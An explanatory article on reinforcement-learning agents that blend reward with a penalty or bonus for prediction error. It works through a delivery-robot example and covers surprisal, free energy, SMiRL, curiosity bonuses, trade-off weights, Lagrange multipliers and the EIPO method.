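# Agents that maximise reward and minimise prediction error in a single objective

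## What does it mean to combine reward and prediction error in one objective?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An agent is a program that acts and gets feedback on its actions, and reward is a number that the designer attaches to outcomes, such as points in a game. In a second line of work, which draws as much on neuroscience as on computing, researchers study agents that try to reduce prediction error, the mismatch between what they predict and what they observe. Both goals can be combined in one formula, and researchers have used it to build quite different agents.

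Take a delivery robot. Its owner credits it with 10 units of reward for each parcel and charges it whenever its sensors report something it had not expected, such as a locked gate or a cyclist coming out of a side street. The robot's objective is then

J(π) = E[Σ(r − λe)]

Here r is the reward at one step, e is the prediction error at that step, and λ, the blend weight, is the number of reward units the robot will give up to avoid one unit of error. The sum runs over the steps of a working day. Without the error term, it would be the return, which an ordinary reinforcement learner maximises. Many designs discount the return, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. The policy π is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each situation, and E is the average over all the chance outcomes that could occur while the robot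 follows that rule.

Suppose the robot can cross town through a market, with a reward of 10 and 6 units of surprise, or along a canal path, with a reward of 8 and 1 unit of surprise. With λ = 0.5, the market scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the canal scores 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so the robot takes the canal. With λ = 0, it would maximise reward alone and take the market.

The robot example is invented, but *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar concern, that a robot trained only on reward has no incentive to move in ways the people around it can forecast. The agent maximises discounted return minus k times the entropy rate of its trajectory, which is the average surprise per step that even a perfect forecaster would face. Like λ, k sets the weight of predictability relative to reward.

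*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) calls reward extrinsic when an expert supplies it for a particular task, and intrinsic when the agent computes it by comparing pieces of information, whatever they mean. In the combined objective, the reward term is extrinsic and the prediction error term is intrinsic. Because the error term ignores meaning, a flickering street lamp and a child running into the road may penalise a robot equally. The error term also changes as the robot learns. A parcel is worth 10 units every day, but a cyclist adds a smaller penalty the tenth time than the first, because by then the robot can partly predict him.

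### Measuring surprise

To penalise surprise, the robot needs forecasts. They come from its world model, a learned probability model of what it will observe, given what it has seen and done. If the model gave probability p to what then happened, the surprisal of that event is −ln p, measured in nats. A certain event has a surprisal of 0 nats, a coin flip 0.69, and a one-in-a-hundred event 4.61. Surprisals add along a route because probabilities multiply, so they can be included in a sum of rewards. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, prefer "surprisal" to "surprise" to distinguish the quantity from the feeling. Surprisal always depends on the model, so the same locked gate can have a surprisal of 5 nats for one robot and almost 0 for another.

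Plenty of work uses squared error instead. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), for example, leaves its error term open: it may be the distance or the squared distance between predicted and actual observations, either raw or in some learned feature space. The link to surprisal is simple when the forecast is a bell curve (a Gaussian) with centre m and variance σ². For a reading x,

−ln p(x) = (x − m)²/2σ² + ½ ln(2πσ²)

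where this π is the ordinary 3.14. The first part is squared error, rescaled, and the second does not depend on the reading. Say the robot forecasts 4 metres to the next obstacle with a spread σ of 1 metre, and the sensor reads 6. The miss costs 2 + 0.92 = 2.92 nats.

With σ fixed, minimising squared error is therefore equivalent to minimising surprisal, up to scale and a constant. If the model can learn σ, the two objectives differ. With a predicted spread of 2 metres, the same miss would have a surprisal of only 2.11 nats, though a perfect forecast would have a higher surprisal than before (1.61 nats against 0.92). The constant can also affect behaviour when the policy controls how many steps there are. A positive constant penalises every step, which gives the agent a reason to finish early. If the spread is very narrow, the constant becomes negative and gives the agent a reason to take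 more steps.

"Reward prediction error", a standard phrase in reinforcement learning, means something else. It is the error in a forecast of reward:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the agent's current estimate of the return from situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. If the robot expected 10 from a trip and got 14, δ is +4 and the learning rule raises the estimate. Ordinary reward maximisers use δ all the time as a teaching signal, and nobody asks their policies to keep it small. A detour full of strange sights that pays exactly what the robot expected produces a large e and a δ of zero. The two signals also travel differently. Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, show that even in agents built on a theory of prediction, reward prediction errors pass information backwards in time and not up a hierarchy, which is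 the route that theories of the brain usually assign to sensory errors.

### Free energy: surprisal plus a gap

Surprisal can be hard to compute. The robot's camera delivers images, the robot cares about what caused them, and to find the total probability of an image the model has to add up every possible cause. Variational free energy gets round that sum by working with a guess. Write o for the observation, s for its hidden cause, p(o,s) for the probability the model gives to the pair, and q(s) for the robot's current belief about the cause. Then

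F = Σ q(s) ln[q(s)/p(o,s)]

Every quantity in this formula is one the robot already has. Now p(o,s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), where p(s|o) is the exact belief that Bayes' rule would give after seeing o. Substituting this splits the logarithm:

F = −ln p(o) + Σ q(s) ln[q(s)/p(s|o)]

The first term is the surprisal. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the robot's belief and the exact one, which is never negative and is zero only when the two beliefs agree. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprisal, and improving the belief tightens the bound.

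Suppose a robot believes the pavement ahead is clear with probability 0.8 and blocked with probability 0.2. Its camera shows a dark shape, which happens 10% of the time when the way is clear and 90% of the time when it is blocked. The total probability of a dark shape is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the surprisal is 1.35 nats. If the robot ignores the camera and keeps its old belief, the free energy is F = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.08) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.18) = 1.86, about half a nat above the surprisal. Moving to even odds lowers F to 1.43. Bayes' rule gives a probability of blockage of 0.18/0.26 = 0.69, and at that belief F equals the surprisal of 1.35.

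The robot cannot lower F below 1.35 by further changing its beliefs about this dark shape. It can still change its model, so that dark shapes are less surprising next time, or change where it goes. F averages 0.57 nats per look at the pavement on this street, and 0.36 on a quieter street where the way is blocked only 2% of the time. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) gives the usual names for these three ways of lowering free energy: changing beliefs is perception, changing the model's parameters is learning, and changing the world, and so the observations, is action.

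The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced, uses this piece of statistics to make a very broad claim about living things. Organisms that stay alive keep to a narrow range of states. A healthy fish, to use Buckley and colleagues' example, is nearly always in water. The argument is that organisms must therefore keep their surprisal low, and since they cannot compute it, they keep free energy low instead, by perceiving and acting. Predictive coding is a more modest theory of how a brain might do the perceiving. Higher levels of a hierarchy send predictions down, lower levels send errors back up, and the predictions shift until the errors are small. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, describes predictive coding as a process theory that follows from the principle under certain assumptions. One is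 that the distributions are Gaussian, which makes free energy, up to constants, a sum of squared errors, each divided by its variance so that reliable signals count for more.

None of this is enough for an engineer to decide which agent to build. In the comments under Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader, jamii, complained that Friston's papers do not all implement the same model. Eli Sennesh, a researcher who works with such models, agreed, and compared the principle to a language for writing models down. That seems right, and it means that knowing an agent minimises prediction error reveals little about what it will do until the designer has decided what can lower the error, whether the objective penalises or rewards error, and where the predictions come from.

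### What can lower the error

A commenter in the same thread, paulfchristiano, distinguished two procedures that are both called minimising prediction error. In what he called algorithm A, somebody first translates the agent's preferences into optimistic beliefs about what it will do. The agent then adjusts its beliefs to fit the evidence and acts as it believes it will act. He thought this was equivalent to forming beliefs and separately pursuing what one wants, and called the difference "just an implementation detail". In algorithm B, the agent plans its actions so that its future observations will be easy to predict. It might do this by reading a textbook or by locking itself in a dark room, a worry with its own literature. He thought Friston meant B, was sceptical that B describes people, and warned that evidence for A is not evidence for B.

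The distinction is whether the policy is trained to reduce e, and it need not be. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) uses Dreamer, whose world model learns to predict from stored experience while its policies train on sequences that the model generates. The model minimises a prediction loss, and the policy that performs the task maximises task reward. The two objectives could be written together as return minus λ times error, which would look like J, but the policy would still be trained to maximise only the return. The robot would go through the market at any λ, and its world model would get better at predicting markets.

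*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained by surprise minimising reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a running estimate p(s) of which states it tends to visit, refits it after every step, and gives its policy a reward of r_SMiRL = log p(s) for each state it reaches. When there is also a task, the reward becomes r_task + α·r_SMiRL, which is J with λ = α and surprisal as the error. The policy receives the estimate's parameters as input, so it can plan for how the estimate will change. In one of the paper's illustrations, a robot in changeable weather builds a shelter, which is unfamiliar at first but very predictable afterwards.

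SMiRL is algorithm B in a fairly pure form. It is also evidence against the forum comment's claim that B would be far more complicated to implement. Berseth and colleagues used standard learning algorithms and, in many environments, a density model that treats each part of the state as independent of the rest. The commenter also complained that B has strange implications, and a working implementation does not resolve that complaint.

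The reward term r in J can also be zero. The agent in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (2026) receives no external reward, and its objective penalises the policy for the prediction error of each action it takes.

### Whether surprise costs or pays

Prediction error is a penalty when λ is positive and a bonus when it is negative. At λ = −0.5, the market scores 13 and the canal 8.5, so the robot that took the canal now heads for the market. Researchers have used both signs. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) train one agent to minimise surprise, with reward log p(s), and another to maximise it, with reward −log p(s). In a game where butterflies move at random, the surprise-minimising agent learns to catch them, since a caught butterfly causes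 no more surprises, and the surprise-maximising agent leaves them alone. In a static maze, the minimiser stands still and the maximiser finds the exit.

The older practice in reinforcement learning is to add a bonus for prediction error, which encourages agents to explore. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) has the policy maximise a trade-off between task performance and surprise, and in one version the bonus is exactly the surprisal of the next state. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025) uses a similar bonus for a guided vehicle, which is much like the delivery robot. It adds to the task reward α times the KL divergence between the model's distribution over possible situations before an observation and its distribution afterwards. The paper describes this term as surprise or prediction error, but strictly it measures how much the observation changed the model's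 distribution, so it is closer to information gain.

In a curious agent, the model learns to reduce prediction error while the policy seeks out whatever the model still predicts badly. This works badly around noise, because an unpredictable street lamp keeps producing reward forever. *Curiosity-Critic* recounts a remedy that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, the same year as his original curiosity reward. The remedy rewards the agent for the fall in error after a training step, rather than for the error itself. Such an agent is easy to misclassify because it is designed to reduce prediction error, yet it seeks places where error is currently high, provided that the error will come down. No value of λ in J reproduces this reward, since J depends on the level of the error rather than its change.

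### Where the forecast comes from

Surprisal also depends on what the model learns to predict. Suppose the robot shuttles all day between the depot and one customer. A model that predicts the next state from the current one soon gets every prediction right, and surprisal falls to zero. A model like SMiRL's, which tracks only how often the robot visits each place, gives each a probability of one half, so surprisal stays at 0.69 nats per step. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use a two-state example of this kind to separate their method from SMiRL. Their own training signal, a proxy for the entropy rate, counts only the uncertainty that the world adds after each action. It leaves out the randomness in the robot's own choices, so it matches the true entropy rate only for deterministic policies.

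The forecast can also be fixed so that experience never revises it, which makes it a goal rather than a forecast in the everyday sense. Active inference, the theory that perception, learning and action all minimise free energy, uses a fixed forecast of this kind, called a preference distribution, to encode which outcomes the agent wants. If the robot's preference distribution assigns 0.95 to "delivered by noon" and 0.05 to "late", each late parcel produces 3 nats of surprise and each punctual one 0.05. After a month of late parcels, a learned world model would expect lateness and register almost no surprise at it, but surprise measured against the preference distribution would still be 3 nats per late parcel.

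In the thread under Scott Alexander's post, Sennesh describes a simulation of Friston's that shows how an expectation can become a goal. A car must climb a hill. Friston first lets it learn, by perception alone, a trajectory that leads up the hill. He then switches off perceptual updating, so the car can reduce free energy only by acting, and it climbs. Sennesh calls this cheating. A more charitable description is that the training phase defined the car's reward function.

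*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) observes that active inference tries to do without the notion of reward, yet many implementations treat a task's reward signal as the observation the agent prefers. According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022), the environment provides the reward in reinforcement learning, whereas an active inference agent carries its preferences with it into any environment. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) counts it as an advantage that preferences are part of the agent's model, because this avoids a separate layer of reward design. Someone still has to choose the numerical values of those preferences, however. Active inference agents select actions using expected free energy, which scores predicted outcomes against the preferences and gives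 credit for information.

Finally, a reference policy is a fixed predictor of actions rather than observations. For example, if a predictor trained on the logs of human couriers gives a right turn at some junction a probability of 0.1, a robot's right turn there has a surprisal of 2.3 nats, however predictable the robot's observations on the next street are. In practice, designers usually penalise the KL divergence between the robot's policy and the reference policy, which also depends on how random the robot's own choices are.

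| Family | What can lower the error | Cost or bonus | Source of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-only learning (task policies in Keller and colleagues) | The model | Neither, for the policy | Learned world model |
| Surprise minimisation (Berseth and colleagues) | Model and policy | Cost | Learned density of visited states |
| Predictable control (Jarne Ornia and colleagues) | The policy | Cost | Learned model of transitions |
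| Curiosity (*DREAMer-VXS*) | The model, while the policy seeks error out | Bonus | Learned world model |
| Active inference (Torresan and colleagues) | Beliefs, model and policy | Cost, with credit for information gain | Fixed preference distribution, alongside a learned model |
| Reference-policy training | The policy | Cost | Fixed predictor of actions |

Some agents can be both rewarded and penalised for surprise. Berseth and colleagues added a novelty bonus to SMiRL's penalty for surprise. The bonus compares a state with everything the agent has met in training, while the penalty compares it only with the current episode, so the agent can try something new and then stick to it for the rest of the episode. On a simulated treadmill, the combination produced a better walking gait than SMiRL alone. Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose the sign of λ, which determines whether surprise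 is penalised or rewarded. The agent makes this choice at the start of each episode using a simple trial-and-error rule, and it comes to favour whichever sign moves the entropy of the visited states further from what random behaviour would produce.

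## What does the weight between the two terms do?

Suppose the canal path has closed and the delivery robot has three ways to spend its day. It can wait in a closed room at the depot, for no reward and no surprise. It can carry linen between two wings of a hospital, a routine job that brings 6 units of reward and 2 nats of surprise. Or it can deliver across the busy market, for 10 units and 6 nats. The robot picks the option with the highest r − λe, where r is the reward, e is the surprise and λ is the weight on surprise.

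The room always scores 0, the job scores 6 − 2λ and the market scores 10 − 6λ. The market and the job tie at λ = 1, and the job and the room tie at λ = 3. So the robot goes to the market when λ is below 1, takes the job when λ is between 1 and 3, and stays in the room when λ is above 3. Moving λ from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers the robot's daily reward by 4 units and its prediction error by 4 nats. Moving λ from 1.1 to 2.9 doesn't change the robot's choice, so a designer who tried only those two values might conclude that the weight hardly matters.

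The robot's behaviour jumps because it has only a few options. If it could also choose its speed, and going faster brought more parcels and more surprises, its behaviour might change smoothly. For example, if e nats of surprise let it earn 4√e units, the best e is 4/λ², which is 4 nats at λ = 1, 1 nat at λ = 2 and a quarter of a nat at λ = 4, so the robot slows down gradually as λ rises but never stops completely.

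### An option that no weight selects

If the robot could also choose a school run worth 7 units of reward at 4 nats, no λ would make it do so. This holds even though no other single option offers both more reward and less surprise, since the market surprises the robot more, and the job and the room give less reward. The school run scores higher than the market only if 7 − 4λ > 10 − 6λ, so λ must be above 1.5. It scores higher than the job only if 7 − 4λ > 6 − 2λ, so λ must be below 0.5.

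| Option | Reward, surprise | Score at λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed room | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine job | 6, 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| School run | 7, 4 | 5 | 3 | −1 | −9 |
| Busy market | 10, 6 | 7 | 4 | −2 | −14 |

At any λ, either the job or the market scores higher than the school run. If the robot flips a fair coin each morning to choose between the job and the market, it averages 8 units of reward and 4 nats of surprise, which is one more unit of reward than the school run for the same surprise. The coin flip's score is always halfway between the scores of the job and the market, so at least one of them scores as high as the coin flip or higher.

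*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard names for this distinction. The Pareto front contains every option for which no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The convex hull contains only the options that score highest at some weighting. When only single options are compared, the school run is on the Pareto front but not on the convex hull. The survey adapts an example from a 1982 paper by White, in which an agent with two objectives repeatedly chooses among actions with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always taking the third action gives 1 per step on each objective, while choosing between the other two by coin flip averages 1.5 on each. Strictly alternating between those two also beats the third action if the discount factor is above 0.5, so the robot could alternate between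 the hospital and the market.

If policies may randomise, the averages they can reach form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves this and notes that sweeping through all the weights then finds every Pareto optimal policy, whereas with deterministic policies the sweep can miss some. However, the even lottery is optimal only at λ = 1, where it ties with the job, the market and every other mixture of the two, so training at λ = 1 does not favour even odds over the other options.

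Lotteries are not always acceptable either. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medicine, where it may be unethical to choose a patient's treatment by flipping a coin. They also imagine a mine owner who prefers a site with a little of two minerals over richer sites with only one, because it partly satisfies both sets of clients. If no weighting picks that site, the owner's preference can't be expressed as a weighted sum. Likewise, no value of λ would work for somebody who wanted the robot on the school run every day.

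### More penalty means less error and less reward

In the example, error and reward both fell each time λ crossed a threshold. This is true of any such objective, and the proof is short. Write G for a policy's expected return and D for its expected total error. Let policy 1 be optimal at weight λ₁ and policy 2 at a larger weight λ₂. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

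G₁ − λ₁D₁ ≥ G₂ − λ₁D₂

G₂ − λ₂D₂ ≥ G₁ − λ₂D₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the returns and leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁)(D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0

Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, D₁ must be at least D₂, so error falls or stays level. The first inequality also rearranges to G₁ − G₂ ≥ λ₁(D₁ − D₂). If λ₁ is zero or positive, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so reward falls or stays level too. For negative weights, error still falls or stays level, but reward rises or stays level as λ increases towards zero. This is consistent with the case λ = 0, where the agent maximises reward alone and so should collect the most of it.

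The proof requires each policy to be a true optimum and a policy's error to stay the same while λ changes. It requires no assumption about the environment, the number of policies or how the designer measures error. In practice, training often stops at a local optimum, so an agent can get more reward at a higher weight. One simulated runner in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' experiments did, though the gain was smaller than the spread between runs.

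When the robot has a finite set of options, a small enough penalty only breaks ties, without reducing the reward it gets. Suppose a covered arcade offers a second way through the market that also gives a reward of 10 but has only 5 nats of surprise. At λ = 0 the robot is indifferent between the two routes, and at λ = 0.001 it takes the arcade. At the other extreme, when λ is very large, the robot minimises error first and uses reward to break ties. It would accept 1 unit of reward to guard the closed room while it sat there, but at any λ above 3 it would stay in the room.

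### Units, and λ as a price

What counts as a small λ depends on the units of reward. Multiply every reward by ten and the objective becomes

10r − λe = 10(r − (λ/10)e)

Multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect on which policy is best as dividing λ, the weight on prediction error, by ten, because scaling the whole objective doesn't change which policy is best. For example, a robot with λ = 2 takes the hospital job. If its owner starts counting reward in coins worth a tenth as much, so that the market pays 100 and the hospital job 60, the robot goes to the market even though λ is still 2. The units of error also matter. With squared error, switching the sensors from metres to centimetres multiplies the penalty by 10,000.

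This makes the effect of changing the weight hard to predict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) points out that an engineer who wants to double a power system's output cannot just double the reward for output, because the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear. Doubling the robot's rewards at λ = 2.8 halves the effective weight to 1.4, and the robot stays at the hospital. Doubling them at λ = 1.5 sends the robot to the market, where it delivers more, but not twice as much.

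A designer may find it easier to name a limit than a weight, such as "earn as much as you can, but average no more than 2 nats a day". *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) restates the main theorem of a 1963 paper by Everett, which connects the two. In the robot's terms, if an option is optimal at some λ ≥ 0 and produces D nats, then no option with D nats or fewer earns more reward, because it would also have scored higher at that λ. The hospital job is optimal at λ = 2 and produces 2 nats a day, so it is the best option under that limit.

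The theorem does not guarantee a λ for every limit. Under a limit of 4 nats, the best single option is the school run, which no λ selects. The abstract of Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls the method "fail-safe", meaning that it may not find a solution, but any it finds is a true one. Smoother problems can have a suitable λ for every limit. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* works through a case in which the limited quantity falls continuously from infinity to zero as the multiplier rises, so each positive limit is met by some multiplier. The robot's surprise instead jumps from 6 to 2 to 0 nats.

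Letting the robot choose between its options by lottery fills the gaps. Brooks and Geoffrion suggest that where randomised strategies are acceptable, the problem should have been stated with expectations from the start. The best average reward for an average limit of b nats is then 3b up to 2 nats, 6 + (b − 2) from 2 to 6 nats, and 10 beyond that. The slopes, 3 and 1, are the values of λ at which the robot's best choice changed. λ is therefore the extra reward the robot could earn for each extra nat its owner allowed. With a slightly looser limit, a robot limited to 1 nat a day would gain 3 units per extra nat, one limited to 4 nats would gain 1 unit per extra nat, and one limited to 8 nats would gain nothing.

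*Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) studies the same problem for agents that act over many steps and maximise long-run average reward under a hard limit on average cost. According to *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, an agent with K such limits never needs to randomise in more than K states, so with a single limit on surprise the robot could behave deterministically everywhere except at one junction.

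### When the penalty is an ordinary reward

So far, each option has come with a fixed number of nats, and mixing options has mixed their surprise in proportion. Whether this is right depends on the forecasts. State-action occupancy, written d(s,a), is how often a policy visits situation s and takes action a there, which can be expressed as a share of its time. Expected reward per step is the sum of d(s,a)r(s,a), so it is linear in occupancy. If the world model is fixed, each situation and action also has a fixed expected surprisal c(s,a), and the whole objective is

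Σ d(s,a)[r(s,a) − λc(s,a)]

Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that, in the long-run average version of their method, the two terms can be combined into a single reward function. If the transition probabilities P are known and the weight is k, the agent can add k ln P to its reward at every step and learn one value function instead of two.

Under a fixed model, then, a pure reward maximiser with a redesigned reward could do everything the blended agent does. A commenter on Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* raises a broader version of this objection, asking whether combining several objectives is just normal reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. The commenter still sees reason to keep the parts separate, because a person can then inspect them and change how they combine while the agent is running. For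 the robot with a fixed model, the objection seems mathematically correct to me, but these also seem like good engineering reasons to keep the terms separate.

The model can instead estimate where the robot itself goes, as in the surprise-minimising agents of Berseth and colleagues. Once this estimate matches the true shares d(s), average surprisal equals −Σ d(s) ln d(s), the entropy of the visited states. The penalty is no longer linear in d(s), because the policy affects both the weights in the sum and the values inside the logarithm.

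A penalty on the entropy of visited states favours deterministic behaviour. Suppose a robot spends a share p of its days at a square that gives a reward of 1 and the rest in a yard that gives none. Its score is its average reward, p, minus λ times the entropy, which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and rises to 0.69 nats in the middle. Plotted against p, the score sags between its ends, so it is highest at one of them. At λ = 1, always going to the square scores 1, while an even split scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. With more places and actions, the ends become the corners of the polytope, which are deterministic policies.

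It can also trap the robot in the yard. Always staying there scores 0, and trying the square on one day in a hundred lowers the score to about −0.05, because the rare visits add more entropy than reward. The score doesn't rise above 0 until the robot spends about 65% of its days at the square. A learner that improves by small steps could therefore stay in the yard indefinitely.

With λ = −1, the robot gets a bonus for entropy, the curve bulges upwards, and the best p is about 0.73. The robot now spends more than a quarter of its days in a yard that gives no reward, because variety increases the bonus. This difference in shape also matters in the convex formulation of active inference by Milosevic and colleagues.

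Curvature also changes the value of the coin flip between the job and the market. If the penalty covers the robot's own unpredictability, a fair coin adds 0.69 nats, so the coin flip has 4.69 nats of surprise and no longer beats the school run outright. Going to the market one day in four still does, with 7 units and 3.56 nats. At λ = 1 the coin flip scores 3.31, while the job and the market each score 4, so it no longer ties with them and the robot should choose one of the two and do it every day.

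Jarne Ornia and colleagues use a related fact to avoid the curved penalty. Their proxy for the entropy rate is linear in occupancy, so some deterministic policy minimises it. The proxy equals the true rate for that policy and never exceeds the true rate for any other, so the policy also minimises the true rate. But a policy that maximises the proxy need not maximise the true rate, so the method cannot produce deliberately unpredictable agents.

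### When the model keeps learning

If the agent learns its model, the penalty can change even when λ is fixed. The expected surprisal of an outcome is the entropy of the outcome plus the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the model's, and learning can remove only the KL divergence. Suppose that 3 of the market's 6 nats come from the robot's ignorance of the stallholders' habits. At λ = 2, the untrained robot gives the market a score of −2 and takes the hospital job, which scores 2. If it had first spent a month in the market, the market would have only 3 nats of surprise and would score 4.

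But the robot at λ = 2 goes to the hospital instead of spending a month in the market. It gets better at predicting hospitals, but never gets the experience that would bring its prediction error in the market down to an acceptable level. Two robots with identical rewards and weights can therefore settle on different policies because one of them happened to train in the market. The monotonicity proof doesn't cover this case, because a policy's error now depends on the robot's history as well as on the policy. Curious agents drift towards unfamiliar places instead, because their bonus for prediction error shrinks as places become familiar.

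When sensors are continuous and the forecast is Gaussian, entropy depends on the logarithm of the variance. This logarithm has no lower limit, so a nearly deterministic transition can turn the penalty into a very large bonus. Jarne Ornia and colleagues encountered this problem and used the variance instead of its logarithm, because the two rise and fall together. This keeps the ranking of individual transitions but changes how much reward the agent will give up to move from one to another, so a k tuned for one version may not suit the other.

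### How designers choose λ

According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), weighted sums are by far the most popular way to combine objectives in sequential decision problems. People often choose the weights by hand, picking a λ, training the agent, looking at what it does and trying again. Hayes and colleagues call this "a semi-blind manual process". An engineer who tried λ = 0.5 and λ = 4 would see the market and the closed room, and might never learn that the hospital job was available. Hayes and colleagues give the real example of a controller for a wet clutch, which had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single combined reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining the objectives, and some produced better controllers.

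One alternative is to compute the best policy for every λ in advance and let the owner choose among the results. For the robot, three policies cover every weight from zero upwards. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives, and choosing between 10 units with 6 nats and 6 units with 2 nats is easier than deciding what a nat is worth.

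Another common-sense approach is to match the magnitudes of the two terms so that neither dominates. Smith and colleagues list this kind of calibration among the field's unsolved problems, and the obvious method goes wrong with an error penalty. If the designer sets λ so that the average penalty equals the average reward, the current policy scores exactly zero, the same as the closed room. Calibrating at the market gives λ = 10/6 = 1.67, and the robot moves to the hospital. Recalibrating at the hospital gives λ = 6/2 = 3, and the robot becomes indifferent between working and staying in the closed room.

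A designer can also set a limit on prediction error and let an algorithm find the weight. The usual rule raises λ when error is above the limit and lowers it when error is below. Suppose the limit is 4 nats a day, λ starts at 0.9, and each day λ changes by 0.1 for every nat above or below the limit. On the first day the robot goes to the market, its error is 2 nats above the limit, and λ rises to 1.1. The next day it takes the hospital job, its error is 2 nats below the limit, and λ returns to 0.9. The robot alternates like this forever and averages 8 units of reward and 4 nats of error a day, which is the best the limit allows.

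The alternation is essential. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in another. An agent that picks at random between its two available moves at every step does this perfectly, but no fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees that an agent will learn to do so. They prove that if λ keeps updating, the agent meets its limits in the long run and earns nearly the best possible reward, with a shortfall that shrinks with the step size. However, stopping the updates and keeping the final policy doesn't work, because the policy at any given moment serves only one of the places. They therefore give the agent λ as an input, train it across many values, and keep adjusting λ after deployment.

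The weight can also vary from state to state. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) penalises a robot for departing from what a human operator would do. It uses a separate multiplier for each state and a tolerance that grows with the variability of the operator's behaviour.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong et al., 2022) puts the limit on reward instead of error. It uses a curiosity bonus, so λ is negative in J. The bonus comes from random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for the prediction error of a network that is learning to imitate another, randomly initialised network. This error is large in unfamiliar places. With any fixed bonus, the agent may seek novelty when it could be earning reward, so the paper requires the policy trained with the bonus to earn as much task reward as the best policy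 trained on task reward alone.

Nobody knows in advance how much that best policy would earn, so their algorithm, EIPO, trains a second policy on task reward only, for comparison. Training alternates between the two policies. EIPO uses a nonnegative multiplier α to scale the task reward by 1 + α and leaves the bonus unchanged. By the scaling rule, this is equivalent to dividing the weight on the bonus by 1 + α. α rises when the curious policy earns less than the task-only policy, which reduces the relative weight on curiosity, and falls when the curious policy earns more.

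Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. An agent with the ordinary RND bonus had a 49% probability of outscoring one trained on the game score alone, so on average the bonus did not help. With EIPO, the probability was 65%, with a confidence interval of 62% to 67%. On a small set of games, they also searched for the best fixed weight for each game, and EIPO still did better. No fixed weight worked in every game. One setting greatly improved play in James Bond but harmed it in Yars' Revenge. On the games where curiosity helps most, EIPO's average was slightly above that of its closest rival, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The gains therefore seem to come mainly from games where curiosity had been a distraction.

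EIPO still needs some tuning. It has its own starting value for α and step size, and when Chen and colleagues kept those settings but switched to a different curiosity bonus, the gains were less consistent. Their constraint would also be a strange choice for an error penalty. The delivery robot would have to earn as much as the best reward maximiser, so it would have to go to the market every day, and the penalty could only break ties. For the robot to go to the hospital, its owner would have to specify how much reward it may give up.

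The simplest way to vary the weight is a fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues compared EIPO with an agent whose curiosity bonus shrank steadily during training. The shrinking bonus beat a constant one, but EIPO had a 59% probability of outscoring the shrinking bonus. In most games α rose during training, much as it would under a fixed schedule, but in Carnival it fell towards the end, and the score jumped at the same time.

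For an error penalty, the opposite schedule is sensible. Early in training the world model is poor everywhere, so the penalty mostly punishes the agent for its lack of training. Jarne Ornia and colleagues train the model for a while before the policy starts to learn, then train the policy on reward alone for some steps before adding the penalty. They tune k last, after the settings for the reinforcement learner and the model.

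## What do trained agents do when surprise is penalised or rewarded?

The delivery robot's choices can be worked out by arithmetic, but a trained agent has to find its policy by trial and error, and the result depends heavily on the environment it trains in. The best-known agent trained with a penalty on surprise is SMiRL, from Berseth and colleagues. Its reward is the log-probability of each state it reaches, according to a model fitted to the states it has visited. The agent starts a new record of visited states in every episode. The model scores each new state before the agent adds that state to the record and refits the model. After a batch of episodes, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy.

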